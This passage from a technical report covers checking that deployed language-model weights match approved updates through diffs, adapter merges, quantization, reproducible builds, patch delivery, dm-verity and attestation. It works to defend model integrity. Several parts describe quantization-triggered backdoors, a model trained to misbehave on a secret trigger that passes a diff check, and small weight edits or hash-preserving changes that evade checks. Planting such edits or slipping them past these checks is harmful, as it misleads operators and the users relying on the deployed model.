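Reading only a random sample of the weights saves little time if the operator needs to reliably detect a change to a single weight. A sample that covers half the model has a 50% chance of including the changed weight, and the operator has to read 95% of the model to find it with 95% probability.

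If k weights changed and the sample covers a fraction f of the model, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size. For the example model with 7 billion weights, the results are:

| Weights changed | Weights to sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.65 billion |
| 5 | 3.2 billion |
| 37 | 540 million |
| 1,000 | 21 million |
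| 1 million | 21,000 |
| 70 million | 300 |

The small changes at the top of the table can matter most. Zeroing a few weights ruined OLMo-7B, and an operator looking for a change to five weights would have to read 45% of the model. Finding one of the 37 stray normalization weights would take 540 million reads, and the operator still wouldn't know where the other 36 were.

Sampling saves less time than these numbers suggest, because storage devices return data in blocks. Reading one two-byte weight usually means fetching a block of about 4 KB. The example model fills 3.4 million such blocks, so 21 million weights chosen at random would fall in about 99.8% of them. The operator would fetch nearly the whole file, and fetching the blocks in random order is slower than reading them in sequence.

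Reading data in many small pieces can be much slower than reading it in large ones. On a single storage target, NVIDIA measured 228 MB/s for reads of 128 KiB, or about 1,700 reads per second, and 1.6 GB/s for reads of 16 MiB. At 1,700 reads per second, 21 million reads would take more than three hours, while reading the whole 14 GB in large pieces would take about nine seconds. Making the reads smaller and running more of them in parallel would shorten the three hours, but probably not to nine seconds.

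Comparing a sample of a few hundred weights can quickly detect a gross mistake, such as copying the wrong model to a server, but it can't show that nothing outside the permitted set changed.

### Updates that change most of the model

The comparison also works after a full fine-tune, but the result is much less useful. If supervised fine-tuning changed 6.6 billion weights in the example model, a list of their positions with old and new values would take up roughly 59 GB, twice as much as the two checkpoints together. Since the declaration permits every weight to change, the list can't contain a violation, and even a model trained to misbehave on a secret trigger phrase would pass. Any weights that happened to stay the same offer no assurance either, because nobody specified in advance that they should.

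Reinforcement learning changes fewer BF16 values, but the changes are scattered. *SparseRL-Sync* reports that, in a run on a 30-billion-parameter model, 0.60% of the BF16 values changed between consecutive synchronisations. Only about 5% of the tensors were inactive, so tensor digests would have flagged nearly all the others. A bitwise comparison would have listed about 180 million positions, too many to review one by one.

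The result also depends on which copy the operator compares. In the same run, 99.47% of the weights changed in the trainer's 32-bit master copy, so an operator who compared the master copies would conclude that the update had altered almost every weight. For a claim about the deployed model, the operator should compare the BF16 copies used to serve users.

After a dense update, the comparison can still confirm that the tensors' names, shapes and formats are the same and that any tensors meant to be frozen didn't change. It can also summarise how much each tensor changed. If one layer changed fifty times as much as its neighbours, someone should find out why. But interpreting the summary requires judgement, and an unremarkable one doesn't show that the update is harmless.

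To get a stronger result, the operator has to restrict the update before training begins. It can freeze most of the tensors, keep the change in a separate adapter, or limit the number of changed weights or the size or rank of Δ. This may make the update less effective, but the loss can be small if the operator chooses the weights well. When Qu and colleagues updated 20% of the weights of a small image classifier, its accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 70.7% after retraining all of them from scratch. The choice of weights made a large difference in another of their tests, where updating a random selection left accuracy about 11 percentage points below that of a full update, averaged over all rounds. These networks are far smaller than a language model, so an operator would need to measure the trade-off on its own model.

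## Checking updates that are merged, quantized or reformatted

Training software rarely writes the exact files used in deployment. Before deployment, an operator may merge an adapter into the base weights, store the weights in fewer bits, join several tensors into one or split them across several processors. After such a conversion, the new deployed files can differ from the old ones almost everywhere, even if the approved edit was small. The operator must then check whether the conversion accounts for all the differences.

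### Merging an adapter

To merge a LoRA adapter, a program computes

W′ = W + sBA,

where W is the base matrix, B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Tensors without an adapter keep their old bits. In an adapted matrix, the exact sum usually differs from W at every entry, but the program has to round it to the file's number format, and this changes the update.

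Suppose the format stores only multiples of 0.25, the base weights are already multiples of 0.25, and the update sBA is

[0.3, 0.6; 0.6, 1.2].

The second row is twice the first, so the update has rank one. After rounding, the stored weights change by

[0.25, 0.5; 0.5, 1.25].

Twice the first row would now be [0.5, 1.0], so the rows are no longer multiples of each other and the rank is two. A merged adapter is therefore sure to pass an exact test for low rank before rounding but may fail it afterward, and the same applies to a cryptographic version of the test.

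Rounding can also remove most of a small update. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this on a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. In BF16, the median entry of their adapter's update was 1.5% of one rounding step, and only 2.6% of entries reached the half step needed to move a weight. About 34% of the update's overall size survived the merge. The surviving update also had a different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26 to the original (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's low-precision version of the model, 7% survived, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

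A model can behave differently once an adapter is merged into its weights than it did when evaluators tested it with the adapter separate. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 adapters before and after merging into BF16. Only three of the merged models passed a test set in advance, which required that at least 99% of their answers to 3,406 prompts match those of the unmerged model and that three headline rates move by no more than two percentage points.

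The operator can check a merge by repeating it from the approved base and adapter, rounding the result and comparing it with the serving file bit by bit. Sandha and colleagues check their exported weights this way. The repeated merge should add up the products in BA in the same order and at the same precision as the original, because a tiny difference can push an entry across a rounding midpoint.

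Subtracting the adapter later may not restore the base model. The largest BF16 value below 0.5 is about 0.4980. If an adapter adds 0.003 to it, the sum is about 0.5010, which rounds to 0.5 because BF16 values are spaced twice as far apart just above 0.5 as just below it. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.4970, which rounds to 0.4961, one step below the original value. If the spacing were equal, the subtraction would normally restore the original value. An operator who wants the old model back should reload the old checkpoint.

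### Quantization

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, usually as small integers called codes, with a scale shared by a group of weights. The serving software multiplies each code by the scale to get the weight back. Because weights in a group share a scale, editing one can change the others.

For example, a converter might use codes from −7 to 7 and set each group's scale to the group's largest magnitude divided by 7. The largest weight in the group below is 0.7, so the scale is 0.1. An approved edit doubles that weight to 1.4, which raises the scale to 0.2.

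| Weight before conversion | Old code (scale 0.1) | New code (scale 0.2) | Old value read back | New value read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, edited to 1.4 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.3, untouched | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.6, untouched | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.2, untouched | −2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The untouched 0.3 is now exactly halfway between two codes and rounds up to code 2, which represents 0.4. The other untouched weights keep their values but have new codes. Only the edited weight keeps its code, so a list of changed codes would include every weight except that one.

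If the converter uses only the weights themselves, changing one weight affects only the quantized values in its group. GGUF's "k-quant" formats arrange weights in blocks within superblocks of 256, so a single edit can affect at most 256 weights. The version 42 update in the running example changed 3.9 million entries of one matrix, or about 60 per superblock if they were evenly spread. All 65,536 of that matrix's superblocks would therefore probably differ from the previous quantized version, but the other 299 tensors should still match their old digests.

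Calibration can spread the changes much further. A calibrated converter runs the model on sample text to find which weights matter most, then chooses codes and scales that protect them. GPTQ, a common calibrated method, uses a second-order estimate of how rounding will affect the model's errors (Singh 2025, *GPTQ Quantization in Keras*). An edit to layer 20 changes the inputs to every later layer, so if the operator recalibrates after the edit, the converter may choose different codes in all those layers, even though their original weights are the same.

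Even a tiny change in the calibration data can change a model's quantized weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, recomputed the calibration file for a published model from the same weights and text. Their values differed from the published ones by a median of 0.0055%. When they quantized the unedited weights with the recomputed file, 141 of the model's 335 tensors changed.

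Quantization can also erase an approved edit. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) examined merges of small adapters into 4-bit models. The converter computed new scales to match the merged weights as closely as possible. The median update was 45 to 200 times too small to reach the midpoint between two rounded values, so the conversion produced nearly the original model. After one merge, accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 74.0% without the adapter, a difference within the margin of error.

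### Fusing layers and splitting them across devices

Layer fusion combines operations so that the processor does less work. The simplest kind stacks an attention layer's query, key and value matrices into one tensor. A comparison by name then reports three missing tensors and one new one, even though every weight is still there. Given the layout, a checker can split the new tensor and compare each piece exactly with the original matrix.

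Other kinds of fusion do arithmetic on the weights. For example, some converters multiply each normalization weight into the matrices that follow and then drop the normalization tensor. If a converter did this to the faulty update in which 37 normalization weights had moved by one BF16 step, nearly all 151,552 entries in 37 columns of every following 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would change, because each normalization weight scales one column. Such a fault is much easier to find before fusion, because afterwards the checker can't see directly that 37 small changes in another tensor caused it.

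Splitting a model across devices doesn't change its weights. Each processor holds a slice of a matrix, and joining the slices in the right order restores the original bits, apart from any padding the software added. The digests change, however, because each now covers only a slice. An operator can either reassemble the tensors before hashing or compute the expected digest of each slice from the approved file.

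A model split across several processors can give different answers even when its weights are unchanged. According to the developer Vincent Schmalbach, when each processor computes part of a sum, the number of processors and the connections between them determine the order in which the parts are added. Adding them in a different order can change the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number of GPUs, the GPU version or the number of requests processed together could significantly change a model's responses. A changed answer after a move to new hardware is therefore weak evidence that a weight has changed.

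Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because the order of addition doesn't affect an exact sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a model's output had the same digest when the model was split across six machines as when it ran on one. But most serving software uses floating-point arithmetic, so an operator usually can't expect such a match.

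### Whether conversion tools are reproducible

If a converter always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with the full-precision weights can repeat the conversion and compare digests. The best evidence so far concerns llama.cpp, the open-source program behind the GGUF format. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of platform, build and format ten times each on a single machine, and each combination produced the same file all ten times.

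With default compiler settings, an Apple computer with an ARM processor and a Linux computer with an x86 processor produced different files in three of the four formats tested. The cause was a compiler optimisation that merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, so that the result is rounded once instead of twice. Turning it off made the files match in all four formats. Measured perplexity was then 0.06% higher in the one model and format tested, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The optimisation was still on by default in September 2026.

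The untouched weight of 0.3 shows how such small differences can matter. The exact value of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 is 1.5, which rounds to code 2. In standard 64-bit arithmetic the result is slightly below 1.5, so a converter that calculated it this way would store code 1, and the model would use 0.2 for the weight instead of 0.4.

Publishers rarely disclose enough for others to repeat a conversion. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded the full build environment. They then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. The published information was enough to reproduce only one file. After they supplied the compiler setting and the exact format of each tensor, seven of the eight matched on x86 and five on ARM. Two of the failures on ARM came from blocks of zeros that were encoded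 differently but had the same numerical value.

The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp, which compiled its quantization code for the build machine's processor. None of the six builds that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it. A later patch lets people turn off this processor-specific compilation, because different machines had been producing different binaries (bmwiedemann, 2025, *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*).

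In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) independently rebuilt five files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The weights in all five matched exactly, but one file matched only after Patodiya stored 32 fused attention tensors in a lower-precision format than the current version of llama.cpp chooses. The first comparison hashed the tensors in file order and wrongly reported every rebuild as different.

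These results don't cover GPTQ or AWQ, calibrated methods that usually run on GPUs. Liu and Tsai, who tested neither, suggest that both methods may need attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what ran. Upgrading the quantization software could also give the same weights different codes. According to the release notes of GPT-QModel, a widely used quantization library, version 7.12.2 changed how one of its methods weighs errors, and GPTQ now excludes inactive inputs.

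### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to compare the old and new checkpoints bit by bit before conversion. The operator has to keep the unconverted checkpoints, and still needs evidence that the converter produced the serving file from the approved checkpoint.

Pinning the converter provides part of that evidence. The declaration can fix the converter's version and build settings, the format of each tensor and the digest of the calibration file. Reusing the old calibration file stops an edit in layer 20 from changing the codes in later layers. As a control, the operator can convert the old checkpoint again. If the result doesn't match the old serving file, the converter or its settings have changed. However, the operator gives up improvements to the converter, and an old calibration file may suit the model less well after many updates.

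In an independent rebuild, a second team converts the approved checkpoint on its own machine and compares the digests of the two results, which guards against a faulty or compromised conversion machine. Every release must then be converted twice, and the second team needs access to the full-precision weights, which most outside auditors don't have. The team also needs complete records of the first conversion. Under Sharif's draft standard, the records would include the digests of the source, the quantized file and the conversion tool, along with the largest error in each layer. But the tool's digest isn't enough to build the same tool on another platform, and Liu and Tsai note that the draft doesn't require the digest of the calibration file.

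Accepting a rebuild that is close but not identical can let edits go undetected. In the k-quant format that Liu and Tsai studied most, harmless differences between machines affected about 0.2% of weights. A checker that had to allow for several possible build environments could miss about two million small edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Liu and Tsai also made small edits to the weights for a single token, which changed the model's next word in two of three trials without crossing any of their statistical thresholds. Requiring an exact match would have exposed all of these edits.

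Keeping the adapter in its own file avoids the merge. The base model's digest stays the same, and many adapters can share one copy of the model. Applying the adapter separately requires extra calculation, but the delay can be small. *Sol-H3* (2026), which describes software for running a video-generation model, reports 24.8 seconds with merged weights and 25.6 seconds with a separate adapter, a difference of 3.24%. Merging also visibly changed the video, including a character's hairstyle.

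An adapter kept separate from a quantized base still needs testing with that base. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) distinguishes the full-precision base plus the adapter, W + ΔW, from the quantized base plus the adapter, Q(W) + ΔW. An evaluator who tests only the full-precision combination tests a different model from the one users get.

An operator can also convert only the changed blocks and copy everything else from the old serving file. Sandha and colleagues do something similar. They keep NVIDIA's scales fixed, so their release differs from NVIDIA's only in the weights of the adapted modules. Fixed scales leave neighbouring weights unchanged but can block the edit. In the example group, a fixed scale of 0.1 can't represent anything above 0.7, so the edit to 1.4 would have no effect. Recalculating the group's scale allows the edit but changes the untouched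 0.3. Either way, anyone who rebuilds the file needs to follow the same patching procedure, since a full conversion might give a different result.

Training can also take rounding into account. Sandha and colleagues round the weights at every training step. Rounding still removes about the same share of the update as it does after ordinary LoRA training, but the part that survives is better. *QA-LoRA* (2023) instead restricts the adapter to adding the same amount to every weight in a group. The converter can then merge the adapter by changing only the group's zero-point, an offset stored beside the scale, so a checker can require every code and scale to stay bit-identical. This makes the adapter less flexible, because it can't adjust weights in the same group separately.

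### Why the served file needs its own tests

A perfect rebuild shows that the converter followed its recipe, but the recipe may produce a bad model. The five Ollama files that Patodiya reproduced were faithful conversions made without calibration data, and each failed all 164 programming tasks. Adding calibration at the same nominal precision raised one 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0 to between 106 and 113 tasks. The uncalibrated recipe did produce a working 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, so a recipe that works for one model may fail for another.

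A malicious developer can exploit the same gap. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that someone could prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves after quantization. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this for language models and called for security checks after quantization. The attack is possible because many different full-precision weights round to the same quantized value, so a model's behaviour before conversion doesn't fully determine its behaviour afterwards. Rebuilding the file can't reveal the problem, because an untampered converter produces the same harmful file.

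*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) again showed that a model can be made to pass checks at full precision and misbehave once quantized. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a small correction to the full-precision weights that makes the quantized model safer. Applying that correction would be another partial update, with its own declaration and checks.

Evaluators therefore need to test the exact file that the operator will serve. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which describes an image model, scored the BF16 export again because users would run that version. The tests should also use the same serving software and chat template. Patodiya found two community files that solved only 5 and 6 of 15 programming tasks because they had no chat template. With the right template and the same weights, they solved 13 and 15. Running the 15 tasks took a median of 30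 seconds per file on one consumer GPU, so they can serve as a quick first check after every conversion. They are designed to catch near-total failure and would miss most subtler changes.

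## Delivering an update and confirming what the serving machines hold

After evaluators approve a file, the operator has to get it onto every machine that answers requests and confirm that each one is using it. Sending the whole checkpoint is the simplest method, but a 14 GB checkpoint takes 280 seconds to send over a 400 Mb/s connection. Operators who update often may prefer to send a patch that contains only the changed weights. But a machine can apply a patch to the wrong version, apply only part of it, or miss it.

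Several detailed schemes come from reinforcement learning, where separate inference machines generate practice answers for the trainer. Those machines don't serve the public, but they also need to hold exactly the version the trainer sent.

### How PULSESync delivers a patch

Miahi and Belilovsky designed a delivery protocol named PULSESync. Each update takes six steps:

1. The trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the previous version, bit by bit, and lists the positions that differ.
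2. It pairs each position with its new value, compresses the list and computes a SHA-256 digest of the complete new weights.
3. It uploads this patch and a signed manifest to shared storage, then sets a ready marker.
4. Each inference machine downloads the patch and overwrites the listed weights.
5. The machine hashes all its weights, including those that the patch didn't touch, and compares the result with the trainer's digest.
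6. If the digests differ, the machine discards its weights and starts again from a full checkpoint.

Checking the digest of the full weights in step 5 detects a damaged download, and also a wrong starting version or a corrupted weight outside the patch. A checksum of the patch alone would not reveal the last two.

The patch holds new weight values instead of differences from the old ones because adding differences can produce wrong weights in two ways. First, the difference may be rounded. If a weight falls from 1.0 to 0.001, the difference is −0.999, which BF16 rounds to −1.0, so a machine that adds it to the old weight gets 0. BF16 can store the difference exactly when a weight changes by less than a factor of two, and most updates are that small, but weights close to zero can easily change by more. Second, a machine may apply the same patch twice after a lost connection. This would add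 each difference twice, whereas the weights stay correct if the machine writes the same new values again.

Ready markers stop machines from reading a patch that is still uploading. The trainer sets a patch's marker only when both the patch and its manifest are in storage. Full checkpoints have separate markers, because they take minutes to upload and the trainer doesn't wait for them. Until a new checkpoint's marker appears, machines that need a full copy use the previous checkpoint.

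Miahi and Belilovsky call these full checkpoints anchors. A new machine has no earlier version to patch, and a machine that has been offline may have missed several patches. Either machine can download the latest anchor and apply the later patches in order, checking the digest after each one. Without anchors, every new machine would have to replay the whole history of patches, and a machine that failed a digest check would have no recent good copy to return to. In their experiments, the trainer published an anchor every 50 steps.

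They timed each operation for a 7-billion-parameter model on a 400 Mb/s network:

| Operation | One patch behind | Full checkpoint plus nine patches |
|---|---|---|
| Download full checkpoint (14 GB) | None | 280 s |
| Download patches (about 108 MB each) | 2.2 s | 19.8 s |
| Decompress | 0.6 s | 5.4 s |
| Overwrite weights | 0.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Hash the whole result | 0.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Total | 3.9 s | 315.1 s |

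Hashing usually takes only about a fifth of the time, even though it checks all 14 GB. But checking 14 GB in 0.8 seconds requires a rate of 17.5 GB/s, about 50 times what Gan and Ghodsi measured on a CPU. At their rate, the machine would spend about 40 seconds checking a patch that took three seconds to download and apply.

A machine that joins just before the next anchor waits longest. It needs 49 patches as well as the checkpoint. At 3.9 seconds each, the patches add about three minutes, bringing the total to nearly eight minutes. PULSESync overwrites the weights in place, so a machine that fails the digest check no longer has a good copy of the old version. An operator who serves the public would need to take the machine out of service during the repair or keep a second copy of the weights.

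Miahi and Belilovsky also ran PULSESync over the public internet on grail, a training platform where volunteers supply the inference machines. In six training runs, every reconstruction matched the trainer's digest. This is good evidence that the patching works, but it also means no mismatch triggered the fallback. An operator can test the fallback by corrupting a patch on purpose.

The 108 MB patches come from these runs, which used a learning rate of 0.000001. At three times that rate, compression fell to about 79-fold, so a patch for the same model would be closer to 180 MB and take about 3.5 seconds to download.

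### Why most weights stay the same

Patches are small because BF16 rounding leaves about 99% of weights unchanged at each step. That figure comes from five models that Miahi and Belilovsky trained on mathematics problems. The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion and Gemma-3 with 4 billion. Each was trained for 400 steps, with four random seeds and a learning rate of 0.000003.

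The learning rate largely determines how far a weight moves. The trainer uses Adam, a common training algorithm, which changes a weight by roughly

|Δw| = η × |m| / √v,

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If the gradient keeps the same value g, then m = g and √v = |g|, so the weight moves by η however large g is. Irregular gradients partly cancel in m, which makes the change smaller. A sudden jump in the gradient can make it larger, but with the settings in these tests it can never exceed 10η.

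The median weight in the 7-billion-parameter model is close to 0.01. At that size, the rounding threshold of |w|/256 is about 0.00004, or 13 times the typical change of 0.000003. A single typical step shows up only in weights below about 0.0008, and roughly 95% of that model's weights are larger.

A weight of 0.01 in the 32-bit master copy takes about 13 steps in the same direction to change its BF16 value, or fewer if it started near a rounding boundary. The share of weights with unchanged BF16 values therefore falls as the number of steps grows, but it stayed above 98% over eight steps and above 97% over 32.

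The share also depends on the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* reports how many weights changed between deliveries of a 30-billion-parameter model, depending on the format:

| Format | Weights changed per million |
|---|---|
| FP32 (the master copy) | 994,600 |
| FP16 | 24,308 |
| BF16 | 6,141 |
| FP8 | 655 |

FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16, so it registers smaller changes. FP8, an 8-bit format, registers far fewer changes. The same training appears to change 37 times as many weights in FP16 as in FP8, so a claim that a certain share of weights "didn't change" means little unless the format is given.

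Rounding can hide a mistake for a long time. Suppose a faulty script trains a normalization tensor that should stay frozen and whose weights start at 1.0. The next BF16 value up is 1.0078, so a master weight has to rise by about 0.0039 before the BF16 copy changes. At 0.000003 per step, that takes about 1,300 steps. Until then, every BF16 comparison would show no change, and the changes would first appear in an update that may be unrelated to the fault. Comparing the master copies would expose the fault much earlier, because a frozen tensor shouldn't change there either.

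Patches save bandwidth only when few weights change. In the uncompressed format that *SparseRL-Sync* uses, each changed weight needs four bytes for its position and two for its value, so a patch is larger than the full BF16 checkpoint when more than a third of the weights change. The version 42 update in the running example changes 3.9 million weights, so its patch would be about 23 MB. A supervised fine-tune that changes 85–94% of the weights would need a patch more than twice the size of the checkpoint, so sending the full checkpoint would use less bandwidth.

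### Other ways to find the changes

PULSESync's trainer keeps a copy of the previous weights for comparison. *SparseRL-Sync* needs such a copy only briefly. Each time the trainer rounds its master weights to BF16, the software compares the values before and after and adds the changed positions to a running list. At the next delivery, it sends the current value at every listed position.

A weight that changes and then returns to its old value stays on this list. The serving machine still gets the right value, but an operator who used the list as a record of the update would count weights that are the same in both versions. The software also fills unchanged positions with NaN while it prepares the patch. If a fault turned a weight into a real NaN, the software might treat it as unchanged and leave it out of the patch.

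To validate the method on the 30-billion-parameter model, the developers applied every update twice, once in full and once as a patch, and compared the results. All layers matched bit for bit at every delivery. This shows the method worked for that model and hardware, but the delivery procedure has no digest step, so it would not detect the damage if a network fault later corrupted the weights on one machine.

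Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, avoid storing the old weights by calculating them. Their software runs the training step backwards:

w_old = (w_new + η × m / √v) / (1 − ηλ).

Here λ is the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The trainer still has all these quantities in memory after the step. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this and other savings cut peak GPU memory by about 41% compared with the most memory-efficient alternative tested. Delivery within one cluster took about 12 seconds, versus 59–66 seconds for the fastest version of PULSESync in the same tests.

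The formula is exact in theory, but rounding during the calculation can introduce small errors, and Peng and colleagues don't claim to recover every old bit. A small error could make the software miss a change. Suppose a master weight has just risen past the boundary between the BF16 values 0.5 and 0.5039. If the calculated old weight is also slightly above that boundary, both versions round to 0.5039, so the software finds no difference and the serving machines keep 0.5. The opposite error, listing a weight that hasn't changed, does no harm because the patch contains its current value.

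For deliveries between clusters, AReaL-DTE writes a manifest that lists a checksum for each piece of the patch and the version the patch builds on. The receiving software confirms that it has that version before applying the patch. These checks guard against damaged downloads and skipped patches, but they would miss a changed weight that was left out of the patch, because the checksums would still be valid. Only a check on the resulting weights would find the omission.

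| System | How it finds changes | What it verifies |
|---|---|---|
| PULSESync | Compares BF16 bits with a stored copy of the old weights | Digest of all the resulting weights after each patch |
| *SparseRL-Sync* | Compares BF16 values before and after each rounding | Match with a full update, in a validation run |
| AReaL-DTE | Calculates the old weights, then compares BF16 bits | Checksums of the patch and the version it builds on |

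Errors can also occur when the training and serving software fuse or order tensors differently, because position 5,000 then refers to a different weight in each layout. AReaL-DTE converts both versions to a common layout before comparing them, then translates each position for the machine that receives it. If the translation were wrong, correct values would end up in the wrong places, and the patch's checksum would still match.

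### A matching digest is not an approval

When a serving machine's digest matches the trainer's, the two hold the same weights, but the match doesn't show that the trainer had permission to change them. If the trainer accidentally alters the 37 normalization weights in the running example, the patch includes those changes and the trainer's digest covers them, so every serving machine passes the check with the faulty weights installed.

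The patch itself can help the operator prevent this. Before release, a separate program can check three things:

- The old version has the digest of the approved baseline.
- Every position in the patch is in the permitted set, and every new value is within the size limits.
- The old version plus the patch has the digest that the serving machines will check.

The last check is necessary because a patch could pass the second one by leaving out a forbidden change in the trainer's new version. In that case, the digests won't match. When all three checks pass and a serving machine reports the final digest, that machine holds the approved baseline plus permitted changes.

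The program that checks the patch should have its own signing key. The trainer's signature on PULSESync's manifest protects the patch from a dishonest storage provider, but not from a faulty or compromised trainer. Serving machines that also require the checker's signature would reject a patch that the trainer published on its own.

### Checking weights as they load

A machine that receives its model as a file can hash the file before loading it, but someone who controls the storage could swap the file in the short gap before the serving software reads it. Hashing the same bytes that go into memory avoids this gap, but usually requires changing the loading software.

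The Linux kernel component dm-verity needs no such changes to check data on every disk read. When a program asks for a 4 KB block, dm-verity checks the block against the trusted root digest of a Merkle tree and returns an error if they don't match. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect changes to their system files.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves language models, applies dm-verity to weights with a tool named Modelwrap. The tool downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums, and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then builds the hash tree and publishes the root digest. Anyone can repeat these steps for a public model and compare the root digests. The serving program, vLLM, needs no modification because reading an altered block returns an error.

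According to Tinfoil, the tree adds about 0.8% to the image's size, or about 110 MB for the 14 GB example model. Building the image took just over four minutes for a 183 GB model and more than 13 minutes for a 554 GB one. The first load from a fast disk took about 80% longer with verification. Tinfoil was measuring its own product, but the code is open source, so others can repeat the measurements.

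This design suits occasional updates better than frequent patches. The image is read-only and the machine receives the root digest when it starts, so changing even one weight requires a new image, a new digest and a restart. Systems such as PULSESync write new values directly into a running model's weights. These writes bypass the disk, where dm-verity runs its checks, so the machine has to hash its memory instead.

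### What attestation leaves unmeasured

All these checks rely on software running on the serving machine, so a compromised machine could report the expected digest while using different weights. Hardware attestation makes this harder. When a machine starts a secure enclave, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the system, the hardware measures the enclave's software and signs the result. A customer can compare this measurement with that of software they trust.

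But the hardware takes this measurement at launch, before the serving software reads the weights from disk, so attestation alone would show which program started but not which model it loaded. Tinfoil therefore passes the root digest to the kernel in its start-up command, which is included in the measurement. The measurement then covers both the expected digest and the software that enforces it. A valid report means that the machine can't load different weights from that image, even though the hardware signed the report before any weights were loaded.

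Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, and the launch report stays the same if they change after that. The measurement covers an adapter, system prompt or setting that the server fetches later from another source only if the measured software checks it. The customer also has to know which root digest to expect, because an unapproved model can also produce a valid attestation report.

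Customers of a private model can't rebuild the image, but they can use the root digest to confirm that they get the same model every time. A partial update changes the digest, and customers can't tell from the new digest whether the operator altered one weight or replaced the entire model.

### Memory faults after loading

After a machine loads the correct weights, hardware faults or deliberate attacks can still change them by flipping bits in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring rows.

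Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, designed an early defence for small image classifiers. They tested six classifiers with 8-bit weights against an attack that searches for the most damaging bits. Depending on the model, the attack needed an average of 3 to 90 bit flips to push accuracy below random guessing.

HASHTAG hashes only the layers that such an attack is most likely to target. To find them, it estimates how much the model's error would grow if each weight changed sign, then ranks the layers by their most sensitive weights. It stores an 8-bit signature for each chosen layer before deployment. While the model runs, it recomputes the signatures and raises an alarm if one differs.

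The signature is a Pearson hash, which processes one byte at a time:

h_new = T[h_old XOR x].

Here x is the next weight and T is a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. If only one weight changes, the hash changes at that step and the final signature must differ too, because each later step maps different inputs to different outputs. If two or more weights change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, and the signature has a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same.

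HASHTAG detected all 50 simulated attacks on each model by hashing one to five layers, depending on the model. It raised no false alarms, because an unchanged layer always gives the same signature. The checks took at most 1.8 milliseconds on a small embedded processor, compared with at least 59 milliseconds to run a model on the same board's GPU.

These results don't apply directly to checking updates to a language model. HASHTAG doesn't check layers it hasn't selected, and Javaheripi and Koushanfar excluded random bit flips because those flips seldom reduced the accuracy of such classifiers. A 1 in 256 chance of missing a change is also far too high for confirming which version a machine holds. Anyone who knew the table and the secret order in which HASHTAG reads the weights could choose changes that leave the signature the same.

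Newer work makes full digests practical in GPU memory. At the largest speed-up that Gan and Ghodsi reported in 2025, hashing the example model with SHA-256 on a GPU would take about 1.4 seconds, similar to PULSESync's 0.8 seconds. Rehashing the model every hour would use less than 0.1% of the machine's time, but a fault could go undetected for up to an hour.

If the serving software has fused, sliced or converted the weights, the original file's digest no longer matches them. The operator can instead hash the weights in memory straight after a verified load and use that digest as the reference. Comparing later hashes with this reference will detect any fault that develops after loading, but not an error the loading software made.

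### Machines left on an old version

An update rarely reaches every machine at once. In PULSESync, each inference machine fetches patches on its own schedule, and a machine that loses its connection keeps the old version until it reconnects. This is usually tolerable in reinforcement learning, since trainers can use answers from slightly outdated weights, but in a public service some users get the old model while others get the new one.

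Sending test questions to the service is an unreliable way to find machines that missed the update. Suppose 3 of 100 machines still run version 41 and each request goes to a random machine. A test of 20 requests has a 54% chance of missing all three, and a test of 100 requests has about a 5% chance. Even a request that reaches an old machine may well get the same answer as it would from an updated one.

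Asking every machine for its version number and digest is much more reliable. The router can then send requests only to machines that report the right digest. The operator needs an independent list of machines, because a list built from the replies would leave out any machine that was forgotten. The digest should be computed from the weights in memory, because a machine may have downloaded version 42 to disk while still answering requests with version 41.

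Another risk is that a machine partway through a patch holds an untested mixture of two versions. Within one cluster, AReaL-DTE reports an update as complete only after it has applied every piece. The surrounding system then controls when new requests may use that version. An operator who patches a live public service needs a similar rule, and should stop sending requests to a machine before overwriting its weights.

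The grail platform also checks the answers themselves, because its operators don't control the volunteers' machines. For each token, the inference machine produces a four-byte fingerprint based on 32 components of the model's internal state. Validators use these fingerprints to reject answers from outdated or modified checkpoints. Unlike a digest from a separate request, this check is tied to the weights that produced a particular answer.

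But the fingerprints are less exact than a digest. Different hardware gives slightly different internal values, so the validators must allow some tolerance. A weight change with an effect smaller than that tolerance could pass, and consecutive versions in this kind of training are very similar.

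## Checking changes to configuration settings

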